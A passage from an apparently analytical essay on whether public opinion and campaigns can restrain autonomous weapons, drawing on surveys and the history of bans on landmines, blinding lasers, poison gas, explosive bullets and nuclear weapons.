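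The two cases differ in an important way, though, because more accurate software could remove the main practical objection to autonomous weapons, while a more effective nuclear strike still causes enormous destruction. A person who accepts a more accurate autonomous drone may be acting on the same concern for civilians that first made them oppose the weapon.

### Soldiers and legislators

The opinions of soldiers and politicians could matter more than the public's, because these groups decide which weapons to buy and use. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed to autonomous weapons than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. Soldiers may think differently now that they have seen drones dominate the war in Ukraine.

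*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their trust may not indicate whether they support international limits, since an officer might trust a system and still want a limit on it, or distrust it and oppose a limit because they expect the enemy to cheat.

For *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz asked British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to consider a future crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In some versions, a computer system could launch the weapons without further human action. The researchers found some evidence that this made the threat more credible or made people more willing to back down, but the results were not entirely consistent across the three samples.

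The study did not ask whether MPs wanted to ban such systems, but it gives a reason why frightening a rival's legislators could benefit a state. A nuclear threat is harder to dismiss when a machine that no one can stop would carry it out, because a leader who can call off an attack may seem to be bluffing. In the two-state game, people's fear of losing control would then raise both V, the gain from having the system alone, and H, the harm if both sides have it.

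### What the surveys cannot show

Most people have thought little about military AI. In the February 2026 poll, 56 per cent of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it, even though a dispute over it was in the news. When Gallup asked whether AI would improve various areas of military operations, 20 to 32 per cent said they didn't know. In the nine-country survey, a third of French respondents did not rate the autonomous defence system. People who do answer may be forming an opinion on the spot, in which case one extra sentence could easily sway them.

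The sponsor's choice of question can influence the result. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", a term that stresses killing. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which worked with Gallup and is concerned with technological competition, reported responses to a scenario in which rivals move first. Both questions are reasonable, but each produced a result that its sponsor could use. Horowitz said at Colgate University that people were more supportive when a question dealt with costs and benefits instead of morality, even if it described the weapons as less effective than human forces (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News).

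The phrase "killer robots" seems to affect public opinion less than one might expect. Critics accuse campaigners of using it to frighten people, but Carpenter found in her 2013 survey that the label did not change people's answers. She and Kevin Young tested this again in a study published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered it afterwards.

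Neither the label nor a reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. But only the most devoted fans reacted this way, and they may differ from other people in ways unrelated to films. Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans who oppose the weapons are worried about the weapons themselves. Their experiment suggests that the label doesn't explain the opposition, but it can't rule out a gradual influence from decades of films that nearly everyone has heard of.

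These surveys also don't measure how much people care. It is easy to tell an interviewer that autonomous weapons are wrong, and none of the surveys measures how many people would vote against a government that built them. The FrameWorks Institute found that even nuclear weapons rank low among Americans' concerns, so a politician could reasonably expect prices or health care to decide the next election.

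### How weak opinions might still restrain leaders

A leader also has to consider how people would react if something went wrong. Few voters may care about autonomous weapons now, but many more would if one killed a bus full of children. The minister who approved it would then face a public that already believed machines should never make such decisions alone. Agreement with that principle was above 6 out of 7 in several countries, so opponents would only need to remind people of it. A cautious minister might therefore refuse the weapon even if no poll showed it to be an election issue.

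Research on other weapons gives this argument some support. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes an experiment on how Americans judge different forms of force. It argues that norms raise the political risks for leaders, who must defend weapons associated with civilian harm to sceptical audiences as necessary or exceptional. Criticism at home and abroad can then make a policy harder to sustain, so a norm may have political consequences even for a leader who decides to break it.

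Public opinion should restrain the use of a weapon more than its development, since laboratory work rarely causes a scandal. This restraint should be weakest when a rival appears to be ahead, because the public is then most willing to accept the weapon. It also depends on people finding out what happened. If survivors of a strike can't tell whether a person approved it, voters on the other side of the world are unlikely to know either.

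A government could also satisfy much of the public while changing little. Most Americans want a person to approve lethal force, but the March 2026 poll did not cover how long that person should take or how much they should know about the target. An operator who approves a list of targets in a few seconds would meet the requirement as most people understand it.

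## How campaigns and shocks lead to treaties

People can dislike a weapon for decades without any government restricting it. Someone has to turn that dislike into a specific demand and persuade enough governments to accept it. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the spread of a norm, or shared expectation about acceptable conduct. The norm first emerges when a few committed people and organisations persuade some governments that a practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, others join quickly in a cascade, partly because they don't want to look disreputable. In the last stage, internalisation, officials and soldiers follow the norm out of habit and no longer argue about it.

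*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) explains that, in Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, a cascade begins only after about a third of all states, including influential ones, have accepted the norm. The landmine ban fits this well. About 60 governments supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. But Finnemore and Sikkink used landmines as one of their examples, so the case does not independently test their theory.

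### How a weapon gets a campaign

Charli Carpenter has studied why activists campaign against some weapons and ignore others. In her account, a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, and a cause gets little attention until one of them adopts it. For weapons that cause humanitarian concern, the gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Governments began to work on new norms for small arms after these gatekeepers took up the issue, but did no such work on depleted uranium ammunition, which the two organisations neglected.

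This is only a correlation. The gatekeepers may have neglected depleted uranium because they expected a campaign to fail. Their choices may also depend on individual employees, who move between organisations and favour issues that match their expertise.

A campaign needs an argument that governments will recognise. The political scientist Richard Price uses "grafting" to mean attaching a new norm to an established one. Campaigners compared landmines with weapons of mass destruction because both threaten large numbers of people, kill indiscriminately and can get out of control. They later described cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, as landmines in practice, because bombs that fail to explode can kill people long afterwards.

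### Landmines and cluster munitions

In the early 1990s, few governments saw anything wrong with anti-personnel mines. The mines were legal, armies used them to defend borders and bases, and hardly anyone disputed their usefulness. Campaigners had to change these attitudes.

Much of the campaigners' evidence came from field hospitals. The ICRC, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published figures showing that mines were injuring more people, over a wider area, than anyone had known. Photographs of people who had lost limbs made the figures more personal. Campaigners also pointed to the cost of clearing farmland and caring for survivors, and studies found that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Some of the message was misleading. Rosert and Sauer note that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary.

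The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 and soon included more than a thousand organisations. Human Rights Watch provided money and access to officials, while the ICRC combined its usual discreet diplomacy with the first public campaign in its history. Activists published lists that praised some governments and shamed others, and Princess Diana attracted press attention. The campaign wanted a complete ban, which was an easy demand to understand.

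The parties to the CCW reviewed their rules on mines in 1995 and 1996 but would not agree to a ban. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then started negotiations outside the United Nations. Only governments that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, though others could attend as observers. If the voting governments failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. The negotiators finished within 14 months.

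These rules prevented opponents from blocking the text, but also made it easy for the largest military powers to stay out. China, India and Russia did not take part. The United States took part but tried to weaken the treaty and then didn't sign it. Even so, Rosert and Sauer credit the treaty with almost completely ending the use, production and trade of these mines, including by many states outside it. They wrote this in 2020, before Russia used mines extensively in Ukraine.

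By February 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all withdrawn from the landmine treaty, citing security concerns related to the war in Ukraine, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first withdrawal from any humanitarian arms control treaty.

Only five of the 164 states that had joined the mine ban by 2022 have withdrawn, but all five border Russia, which never joined, and they are among the members most likely to need mines. The ban required little sacrifice from them while an invasion seemed unlikely, and they withdrew when it seemed more likely, which is hard to reconcile with internalisation.

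The cluster munitions ban followed a similar route. Only 25 states backed a Swedish declaration at the CCW's review conference in 2006, and some people feared that too few would accept Norway's invitation to negotiate in Oslo. Enough European governments accepted, and the group completed a treaty in 2008. AMC Insights (2026) argues that using cluster munitions now harms a government's reputation in a way that it did not before. Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia have all used them despite that harm.

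### Fear of fallout

A shock is an event or a vivid prediction that makes a weapon's harm seem urgent to many people at once. The leading nuclear powers accepted a limit on their own weapons programmes in 1963, after nuclear tests had frightened people around the world. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands was far more powerful than its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout reached islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died that year. More than 30 million people in Japan then signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

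In the United States, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Parents thousands of miles from a test site had reason to worry about their families. In Britain, protesters marched from London to the nuclear weapons facility at Aldermaston in 1958. Levornik (2018), in *What the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots can learn*, draws lessons from the movement behind that march for campaigners against autonomous weapons.

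In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A complete ban failed partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. A ban on atmospheric tests needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect such tests from a distance. The treaty therefore removed most of the fallout that people feared but did not stop the arms race.

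Historians cannot easily separate the effect of public fear from the other causes of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened the leaders of both superpowers the year before, and both governments wanted to make it harder for more countries to develop nuclear weapons. France and China, which still wanted to test in the atmosphere and would have given up much more under the ban, refused to sign.

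### Blinding lasers

Campaigners against blinding lasers had no victims to show. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, but most governments either didn't know that anyone was developing the weapons or thought they were science fiction. The ICRC mainly tried to persuade officials. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of experts on the technical, medical, psychological and legal effects of blinding.

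Campaigners argued that blinding was a permanent, untreatable injury that would leave many veterans isolated and unable to work. This was their reply to people who thought it better to blind a soldier than to kill him. They could also point out that no country still blinded criminals, though many executed them. In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet whose title linked the gas of 1918 to the lasers of the 1990s. Gas had blinded soldiers in the First World War, so the comparison let people picture an injury that no laser had yet caused on a battlefield. Price would call the comparison grafting, and it also served as a substitute for a shock.

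Early in 1995, two types of laser usable against people went on sale, and ministries that had considered the problem remote began to take an interest. The US Department of Defense had opposed a ban, but after lobbying by Human Rights Watch and others, it changed its position and cancelled its research programme shortly before the next international meeting on the subject. Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the department had prohibited the use of lasers to blind people.

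The department still wanted to protect its other lasers. France and Germany preferred a rule against blinding as a method of war, while the United States and Britain wanted to ban only weapons designed to blind permanently. The American version prevailed in a closed meeting, and the CCW's parties adopted it in October 1995.

Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. They kept their dazzlers and could still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons, destroy sensors and even kill people. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) finds the distinction between blinding and killing morally bizarre but easy to explain, because governments knew exactly what they were renouncing. Rosert and Sauer add that the campaign was less concerted than those against landmines and autonomous weapons, and public pressure evidently doesn't have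 to be very strong if the weapon isn't very useful.

### Bullets and the case for acting early

The ban on blinding lasers is the usual example of a rule that came in time. The ICRC cites it in its advocacy paper on autonomous weapons as proof that early action works. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* draws a similar lesson by contrasting lasers with landmines, where restrictions came late and have proved easier to reverse. But mines were also more useful to armies than blinding lasers, so the contrast doesn't show how much timing mattered.

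In *A matter of time*, Percy and Renic (2025) make a more careful argument for acting early. They accept that rules written before a weapon is used in battle have serious drawbacks. Nobody knows how the technology will develop, so a rule may cover too much or too little. Campaigners also can't point to anyone the weapon has hurt. At The Hague in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected to a ban on gas shells because nobody had yet developed them and their cruelty was unproven.

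Percy and Renic argue that an early rule should be judged both by its effect on the weapon and by its usefulness to people who write later rules. Their best example is a series of rules on bullets. By 1867, engineers had made bullets that exploded on contact with soft surfaces, including human bodies. Russia offered to renounce them if others did, and in 1868 its conference produced the St Petersburg Declaration, which bans explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Britain obtained a clause that limited the declaration to wars between its signatories. All 19 were European, so British forces could still use the bullets in colonial wars.

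In the 1890s Britain began to make expanding bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta. The government argued that the bullets did not violate the St Petersburg Declaration because they did not explode, but it had more difficulty denying that they violated the declaration's spirit. At The Hague in 1899, the president of the commission that examined the issue reminded Britain that it had approved very similar language at St Petersburg. Other delegations supported a ban on expanding bullets partly out of self-interest, since it would mainly affect Britain. The British government accepted the ban in 1907 because of the damage to its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullets.

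The declaration initially protected only Europeans from one type of bullet, but it helped to produce much broader rules. Governments later based other rules, including the ban on fragments that X-rays can't detect, on the same principle against unnecessary suffering. Any new bullet for the US armed forces must also pass a legal review that considers this principle.

Percy and Renic say that the St Petersburg Declaration's ban on explosive bullets has gone mostly unchallenged. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European land forces, disagrees. It points out that explosive rounds for heavy machine guns, small grenades and light cannon shells are now common on the battlefield, and considers them all apparent violations. It thinks the rule on expanding bullets, which grew out of the declaration, has lasted better, though designers can produce similar wounds by other means.

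This history supports the claim that early rules can be useful, but the claim is hard to test because, given enough time, almost any failed rule can be described as a foundation for a later one. Percy and Renic also apply their argument to air warfare, where the early rules did not stop the bombing of cities in two world wars. They don't promise that better rules will follow, and they acknowledge that arms control can unravel. Their argument is a reason for governments to write rules on autonomous weapons now, even though those rules may not protect anyone soon.

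### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons began among academics, some of whom founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. It gained political influence only after Human Rights Watch adopted the cause in 2012. In April 2013 a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London, and within months governments were discussing the weapons at the United Nations. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

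Scientists gave it further publicity. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning of a "military AI arms race" (Sauer 2016, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*). Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, later helped produce *Slaughterbots*, a film about small drones that hunt and kill people. Like the ICRC's pamphlet on lasers, the film used a vivid prediction in place of real victims.

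Rosert and Sauer nevertheless think the campaign relied too much on methods that had worked against other weapons. The table compares the three cases. Its entries on autonomous weapons up to 2020 are based on their account.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that campaigners could show | Lost limbs, with photographs and hospital figures | Blindness, with gas victims as a comparison | No distinctive injury |
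| What the rule has to define | An object | A laser designed to blind | A function that many weapons could have |
| Military value | Disputed once campaigners had studied it | Low | Potentially high |
| Where governments reached or seek a rule | Outside the UN, with voting | CCW, by consensus | CCW, by consensus |
| Leading governments | Canada | Sweden and France | None with enough influence |

The name "killer robots" is one obstacle to a ban. Carpenter found that it did not change people's answers in surveys, but Rosert and Sauer worry that it makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which lets opponents of a ban dismiss the diplomatic talks as premature. The campaign against laser weapons also had trouble because they sounded like science fiction, until companies began to advertise them.

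Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* makes its most important criticism against the claim that autonomous weapons can't tell civilians from soldiers. Campaigners borrowed this argument from the case against landmines, which will always explode under whoever steps on them, whereas software can improve. The paper argues that anyone who objects to autonomous weapons only because they can't make this distinction will have to accept them if they become able to. Rosendorf and colleagues' drone experiment supports this.

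Some opponents of autonomous weapons would argue that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, rather than that the machines are inaccurate. Better software wouldn't weaken the dignity argument, and they expect the public to react to it more strongly. Survey evidence on the public's reaction is mixed, so the dignity argument may hold up better than the accuracy argument as the technology improves, but it may not be more persuasive.

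Rosert and Sauer also recommend a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, instead of a ban on a type of weapon. Diplomats would then not have to decide exactly which drones count as autonomous. But unless they specified what "meaningful" requires, an operator's hurried approval could count as meaningful control.

Finally, they suggest changing how the CCW makes decisions. Its parties traditionally decide by consensus, but the convention doesn't strictly require it, so they could vote instead. Voting would stop a single government from blocking a text, but it could not make Russia or the United States accept a new protocol, so the protocol might bind much the same states as a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

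In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW because only 30 of its parties supported a ban and no influential country was leading them. Support has grown since then. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz 2026) reports that 42 states, including the Nordic countries, declared an urgent need to regulate autonomous weapons in September 2025. By late 2026, more than 100 states favoured a new treaty. AMC Insights therefore recommends a process like the one in Oslo, with a deadline, voting and a role for civil society.

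Such a process could probably produce a treaty, but the numbers are not good evidence that a cascade will reach the leading powers. Finnemore and Sikkink thought some states were critical to a norm because it can't achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to the mine ban because they produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. For autonomous weapons, the obvious critical states are the United States, Russia and China, and at least the first two oppose binding rules. Campaigners also face worse conditions than in 1997. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) offers them strategies for what its subtitle calls "challenging times".

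### Whether recent wars have acted as a shock

Campaigners against autonomous weapons no longer rely only on predictions. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes daily battlefield casualties from these weapons in the war between Russia and Ukraine. If such reports had acted as a shock, we would expect more people to know about the weapons and governments to have changed their positions in response.

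The public shows little sign of this. In the American poll of February 2026, most people had heard little or nothing about military AI. More governments do want a treaty than in 2020, and the wars may have persuaded some of them. But campaigners and diplomats were working for a treaty throughout those years, so support might have grown without the wars.

Percy and Renic's history of air warfare suggests why the war in Ukraine has not had a greater effect. They argue that how much a weapon shocks people depends as much on the audience as on the weapon, and that governments overrode moral objections to bombing cities when they believed they were fighting for survival. Ukraine is fighting an invader, so many people who would otherwise dislike autonomous drones may be reluctant to deny it a useful weapon. The war has clearly weakened arms control in one respect, by leading five of Russia's neighbours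 to abandon the mine ban.

In Gaza, people approve the targets proposed by Israel's targeting software, Lavender and The Gospel, so critics can blame civilian deaths on the software, the officers who use it or the government that sets the rules for bombing. This makes the deaths poor evidence that a treaty on autonomous weapons in particular is needed.

The reported use of AI in Iran has been even less helpful to campaigners. Supporters of the technology cite Israel's reported killing of a nuclear scientist there as an example of its precision. Even a disaster may not lead to a treaty. In 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Crootof notes that the ship's Aegis system, which can attack targets automatically, may have contributed to the mistake. Several navies still use Aegis, and even the strongest critics of autonomous weapons have not called its use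 illegal.

A clearer case could still have a greater effect, particularly if investigators could prove that a drone had chosen to attack civilians without human approval. Renic warns that a campaign can damage itself by using shock carelessly. If activists blamed autonomy for a massacre and an officer turned out to have ordered the strike, governments could more easily dismiss the next report.

### How much public pressure can achieve

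Crootof is sceptical that public opinion can do much. Her article on the laser ban combines her own criteria with those of Watts into a list of twelve factors that help a ban succeed. In her view, only one, civil society engagement, favours a ban on autonomous weapons, and the rest are irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable. She compares autonomous weapons to the crossbow and the submarine, which nobody managed to ban.

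Crootof also doubts that polls can make up for this through the Martens Clause. Lawyers usually use the clause to support other legal arguments, so it is weak on its own. Carpenter's 2013 survey, which campaigners often cite, described weapons that fire "without a human in the loop". Crootof thinks respondents may have imagined weapons under no restraint, and might have answered differently about a weapon with limits programmed in advance. Human Rights Watch replies that "public conscience", the clause's term, has no settled definition and that both opinion and morality can help to shape it. This argument makes polls legally relevant, but it gives a government that wants the weapons little reason to follow them.

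A better objection is that Crootof's twelve factors are not independent, so counting civil society as only one of them leaves out its influence on the other eleven. Hardly anyone disputed that landmines were useful until campaigners studied how the mines affected wars. Lobbying also helped turn the Pentagon from an opponent of the laser ban into a supporter.

This influence has limits. In the 1990s, campaigners could persuade armies that they would manage without mines and blinding lasers because this was largely true. Russia's neighbours no longer believe they can manage without mines. It will be harder still to persuade officers who have watched drones dominate the war in Ukraine to forgo more capable ones. On present evidence, Crootof is right that public opinion won't bring about a complete ban.

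She is more hopeful about partial limits, because governments sometimes regulate weapons they refuse to prohibit. She would like a new framework convention on autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation. The test ban is an encouraging precedent, because public fear helped to end most fallout, though not the arms race. A comparable rule might ban autonomous weapons that hunt people in towns but allow those that defend ships. Such a rule would be harder to agree on than the test ban, because the superpowers could develop their bombs almost as well underground, while an army fighting in a town may have no equally good alternative to autonomous weapons.

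## What past restrictions on weapons show

People remember the treaties on landmines, lasers and nuclear tests partly because countries agreed to them at all, so these treaties are a poor guide to how restrictions usually turn out. The summary table in Scharre and Lamberth's survey is a broader record, listing 44 attempts to restrict a weapon, from antiquity to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

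### The record up to 2022

For each attempt to restrict a weapon, Scharre and Lamberth name the motive and say briefly whether the restriction worked. They judge success by whether states held back, so a restriction can succeed even if a few states broke it. They describe the results in phrases such as "mixed, but generally successful" rather than rating them on a scale, so sorting them into groups takes some judgement.

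| Motive | Successful | Successful with a qualification | Mixed or partial | Short-lived or later collapsed | Failed | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid unnecessary suffering | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Reduce civilian casualties | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Keep rivals' relations stable | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Limit arms races | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
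| Keep political control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Prevent treachery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Several motives | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 14 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 44 |

Of the 41 attempts whose outcome is known, 24 (59 per cent) succeeded fully or with a qualification. Rules meant only to protect civilians did worst, with four of the six outright failures and no unqualified success. Three of the four failed rules let armies use the weapon in some ways but not others. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which did better, prohibited the weapon itself. A rule that let armies use autonomous weapons against only some targets would resemble the ones that failed.

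The percentage depends on what counts as one attempt. Five agreements on American and Russian nuclear arsenals count as a single success, while submarines account for two failures. A restriction also needs no minimum duration to count as a success. The Strasbourg Agreement of 1675, which banned poisoned bullets for only one war, is counted as one, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted 30 years, is among those that collapsed. Four of the 14 unqualified successes keep weapons out of Antarctica, the seabed, outer space and the moon, where states had little to gain by putting them.

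The verdicts are also out of date. Since 2022, five states have left the mine ban, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, has expired. The table leaves out the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. That treaty would probably count as a failure by Scharre and Lamberth's standard.

### Feared weapons that spread anyway

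A more serious problem is that the table includes only weapons that someone tried to restrict, so it can't show how likely a feared weapon is to be restricted. If there were one other feared weapon that nobody tried to restrict for each of the 41 attempts, the share of feared weapons successfully restricted would be 29 per cent instead of 59. The true figure is unknown because nobody has a full list of feared weapons, but Scharre and Lamberth themselves call arms control "the exception rather than the rule".

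No treaty deals specifically with fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it, although military officials have compared the blast to a small nuclear explosion. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* reports that the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War worried that Iraq would use these weapons. The coalition then used them itself against Iraqi troops.

No treaty bans high explosive shells, cyber weapons or armed drones, or caps their numbers, though the general laws of war apply to all three. High explosive shells killed far more soldiers in the First World War than gas did, and armies still fire them. Cyber weapons have spread with almost no agreed limits, and export controls have done little to stop the spread of armed drones.

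Omissions could also bias the count the other way, since governments may have quietly dropped frightening ideas for weapons before anyone proposed a rule, and such decisions would leave few records. But when armies wanted a weapon, fear of it usually led more of them to acquire it.

### Poison gas

At The Hague in 1899, governments banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. No such shell existed yet, and Price and Tannenwald think the delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't expect it to matter.

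In August 1914, French troops threw tear gas grenades, which had no effect in the open air. Germany didn't want to miss out on a useful weapon, so it fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops in October and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops the following January. Neither attack worked, and in the second the chemical liquefied in the cold. At Ypres in April 1915, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles, but this defence was weak because it had already fired gas shells twice.

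Fear of the enemy's gas helped to start the gas race of the First World War. American newspapers had wrongly reported that France had a poison gas shell, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest this may have spurred Germany to develop its own. By 1918 the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

After the First World War, supporters of gas accidentally helped get it banned. Chemical companies wanted tariffs, and chemical warfare departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what new gases could do. Opponents repeated their claims, and the resulting alarm led diplomats to consider a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised treating gas like high explosives and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans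 Hughes, insisted on a complete ban.

The delegates agreed because the ban seemed only to repeat earlier ones and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. France never ratified the treaty, but negotiators reused the clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Although the 1899 rule had failed completely in the war, it made the 1925 rule easier to agree on.

### Why armies held back from gas in the Second World War

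All the major powers had chemical weapons when the Second World War began, and many had reserved the right to retaliate with them. Japan used gas on a small scale in China, and Germany murdered people with it in the Holocaust, but the major powers hardly used it against each other on the battlefield.

Scharre and Lamberth say armies held back from using gas because they had learned that it would not decide battles, expected the enemy to reply in kind, and had a simple rule to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that rivals can keep to "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, but only against ports the Germans had captured, because it thought explosive bombs would work better on the beaches.

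Price and Tannenwald think these reasons are not enough without a taboo. They point out that gas could have been very useful at Dunkirk, on D-Day and against Japanese troops in caves on Pacific islands. They also think the United States did not have to fear retaliation from Japan, which is debatable because Japan had gas and had used it in China. Their examples from Korea and France's wars in Indochina and Algeria are stronger. Vietnam supports their argument only if tear gas doesn't count, because American troops used a lot of it there.

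They also ask why leaders feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs, which could do at least as much damage. They answer that decades of condemnation had made using gas seem like crossing a special threshold. Condemnation had also discouraged armies from training with gas, so even their lack of readiness was partly an effect of the taboo. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because evidence of either fear of retaliation or lack of preparation then seems to support it.

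Scholars disagree about where the taboo came from. Price emphasises accidents, such as the early ban and the scare campaign that backfired. *The development of the norm against the use of poison* (Moon, 2008) traces it to a much older revulsion against poison, which people associated with treachery and invisible harm. If Moon is right, campaigners would find it harder to create a similar taboo against a weapon with no such history.

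The taboo on gas has protected some people much better than others. The 1899 ban applied only if every country in a war had signed it. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to be ranked as a civilised nation. Price and Tannenwald see this as part of the taboo's history, because Europeans had made restraint a mark of civilised countries. Ethiopia also had no gas to retaliate with, which explains Italy's decision equally well.

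Violators' public statements about gas have changed, though. In 1915 Germany argued that gas was no crueller than shellfire. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, but admitted it only in the last year of the war and still claimed to support the general ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession as well as use, and by 2022 its members had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks under international supervision.

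A large gas attack in Syria in 2013 tested the taboo again. Price (2013) notes in *The World's Red Line* that the attack moved other governments to act when more than 100,000 casualties had not. In a blog post that year, Price (2013) argued that the attack had reinforced the taboo, because both sides denied using gas and Syria joined the convention. But Bashar al-Assad's government used gas again after joining, even though its denials suggest it knew other governments would condemn the attacks.

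### The failed plan to control atomic weapons

Nuclear weapons frightened people more than gas did, but governments have restricted them less. In 1946, a report named after the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making bomb material, and inspect national power stations. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, this radical plan won support because many people expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, the last one had discredited ordinary politics, and the scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned for international control.

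Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN that June. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The disagreement over who should go first was a form of the problem in the two-state game, because each plan risked leaving one side to face the weapon without having it. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. According to the study excerpted in the compilation, muddled policy, secrecy and security concerns also weakened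 support.

The superpowers later agreed to narrower limits. They kept their nuclear weapons but banned some tests, barred the weapons from the seabed and capped the number of missile launchers. Even these limits depended on there being only two great powers. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it was worried about North Korea and Iran. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 after Russian violations, and both countries had complained that it did not cover China.

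### Whether a taboo restrains nuclear powers

No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation is the obvious reason, but it doesn't explain why the United States didn't use them in the first decade after the Second World War, when the Soviet Union had little ability to strike back. Tannenwald and Price argue that a taboo against using nuclear weapons gradually formed.

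In 1945 few American leaders thought the atomic bomb had crossed a moral line, because firebombing had already destroyed much of urban Japan. President Truman later said that the thought of using the bomb again horrified him. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to make smaller nuclear weapons as acceptable as conventional weapons. But records of their 1953 discussions about Korea suggest that the public's dislike of nuclear weapons worried them more than any material obstacle. During a crisis over two Taiwanese-held islands in 1958, official estimates of how many civilians a nuclear strike would kill there may have made Dulles less keen on the idea. By 1991 the United States had effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq, even though Iraq had none to retaliate with.

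Critics have tested the nuclear taboo by surveying the public. The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* defines a taboo as an unconditional prohibition, stronger than an ordinary norm. By that definition, the experiment in *Atomic Aversion* found no taboo among Americans, only a weak aversion. Sagan and Valentino, who co-wrote *Atomic Aversion*, later asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran that resembled the situation in 1945. They again found little evidence of a taboo, according to *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Joshua Schwartz found high support among Americans for the use of nuclear weapons even when another country used them.

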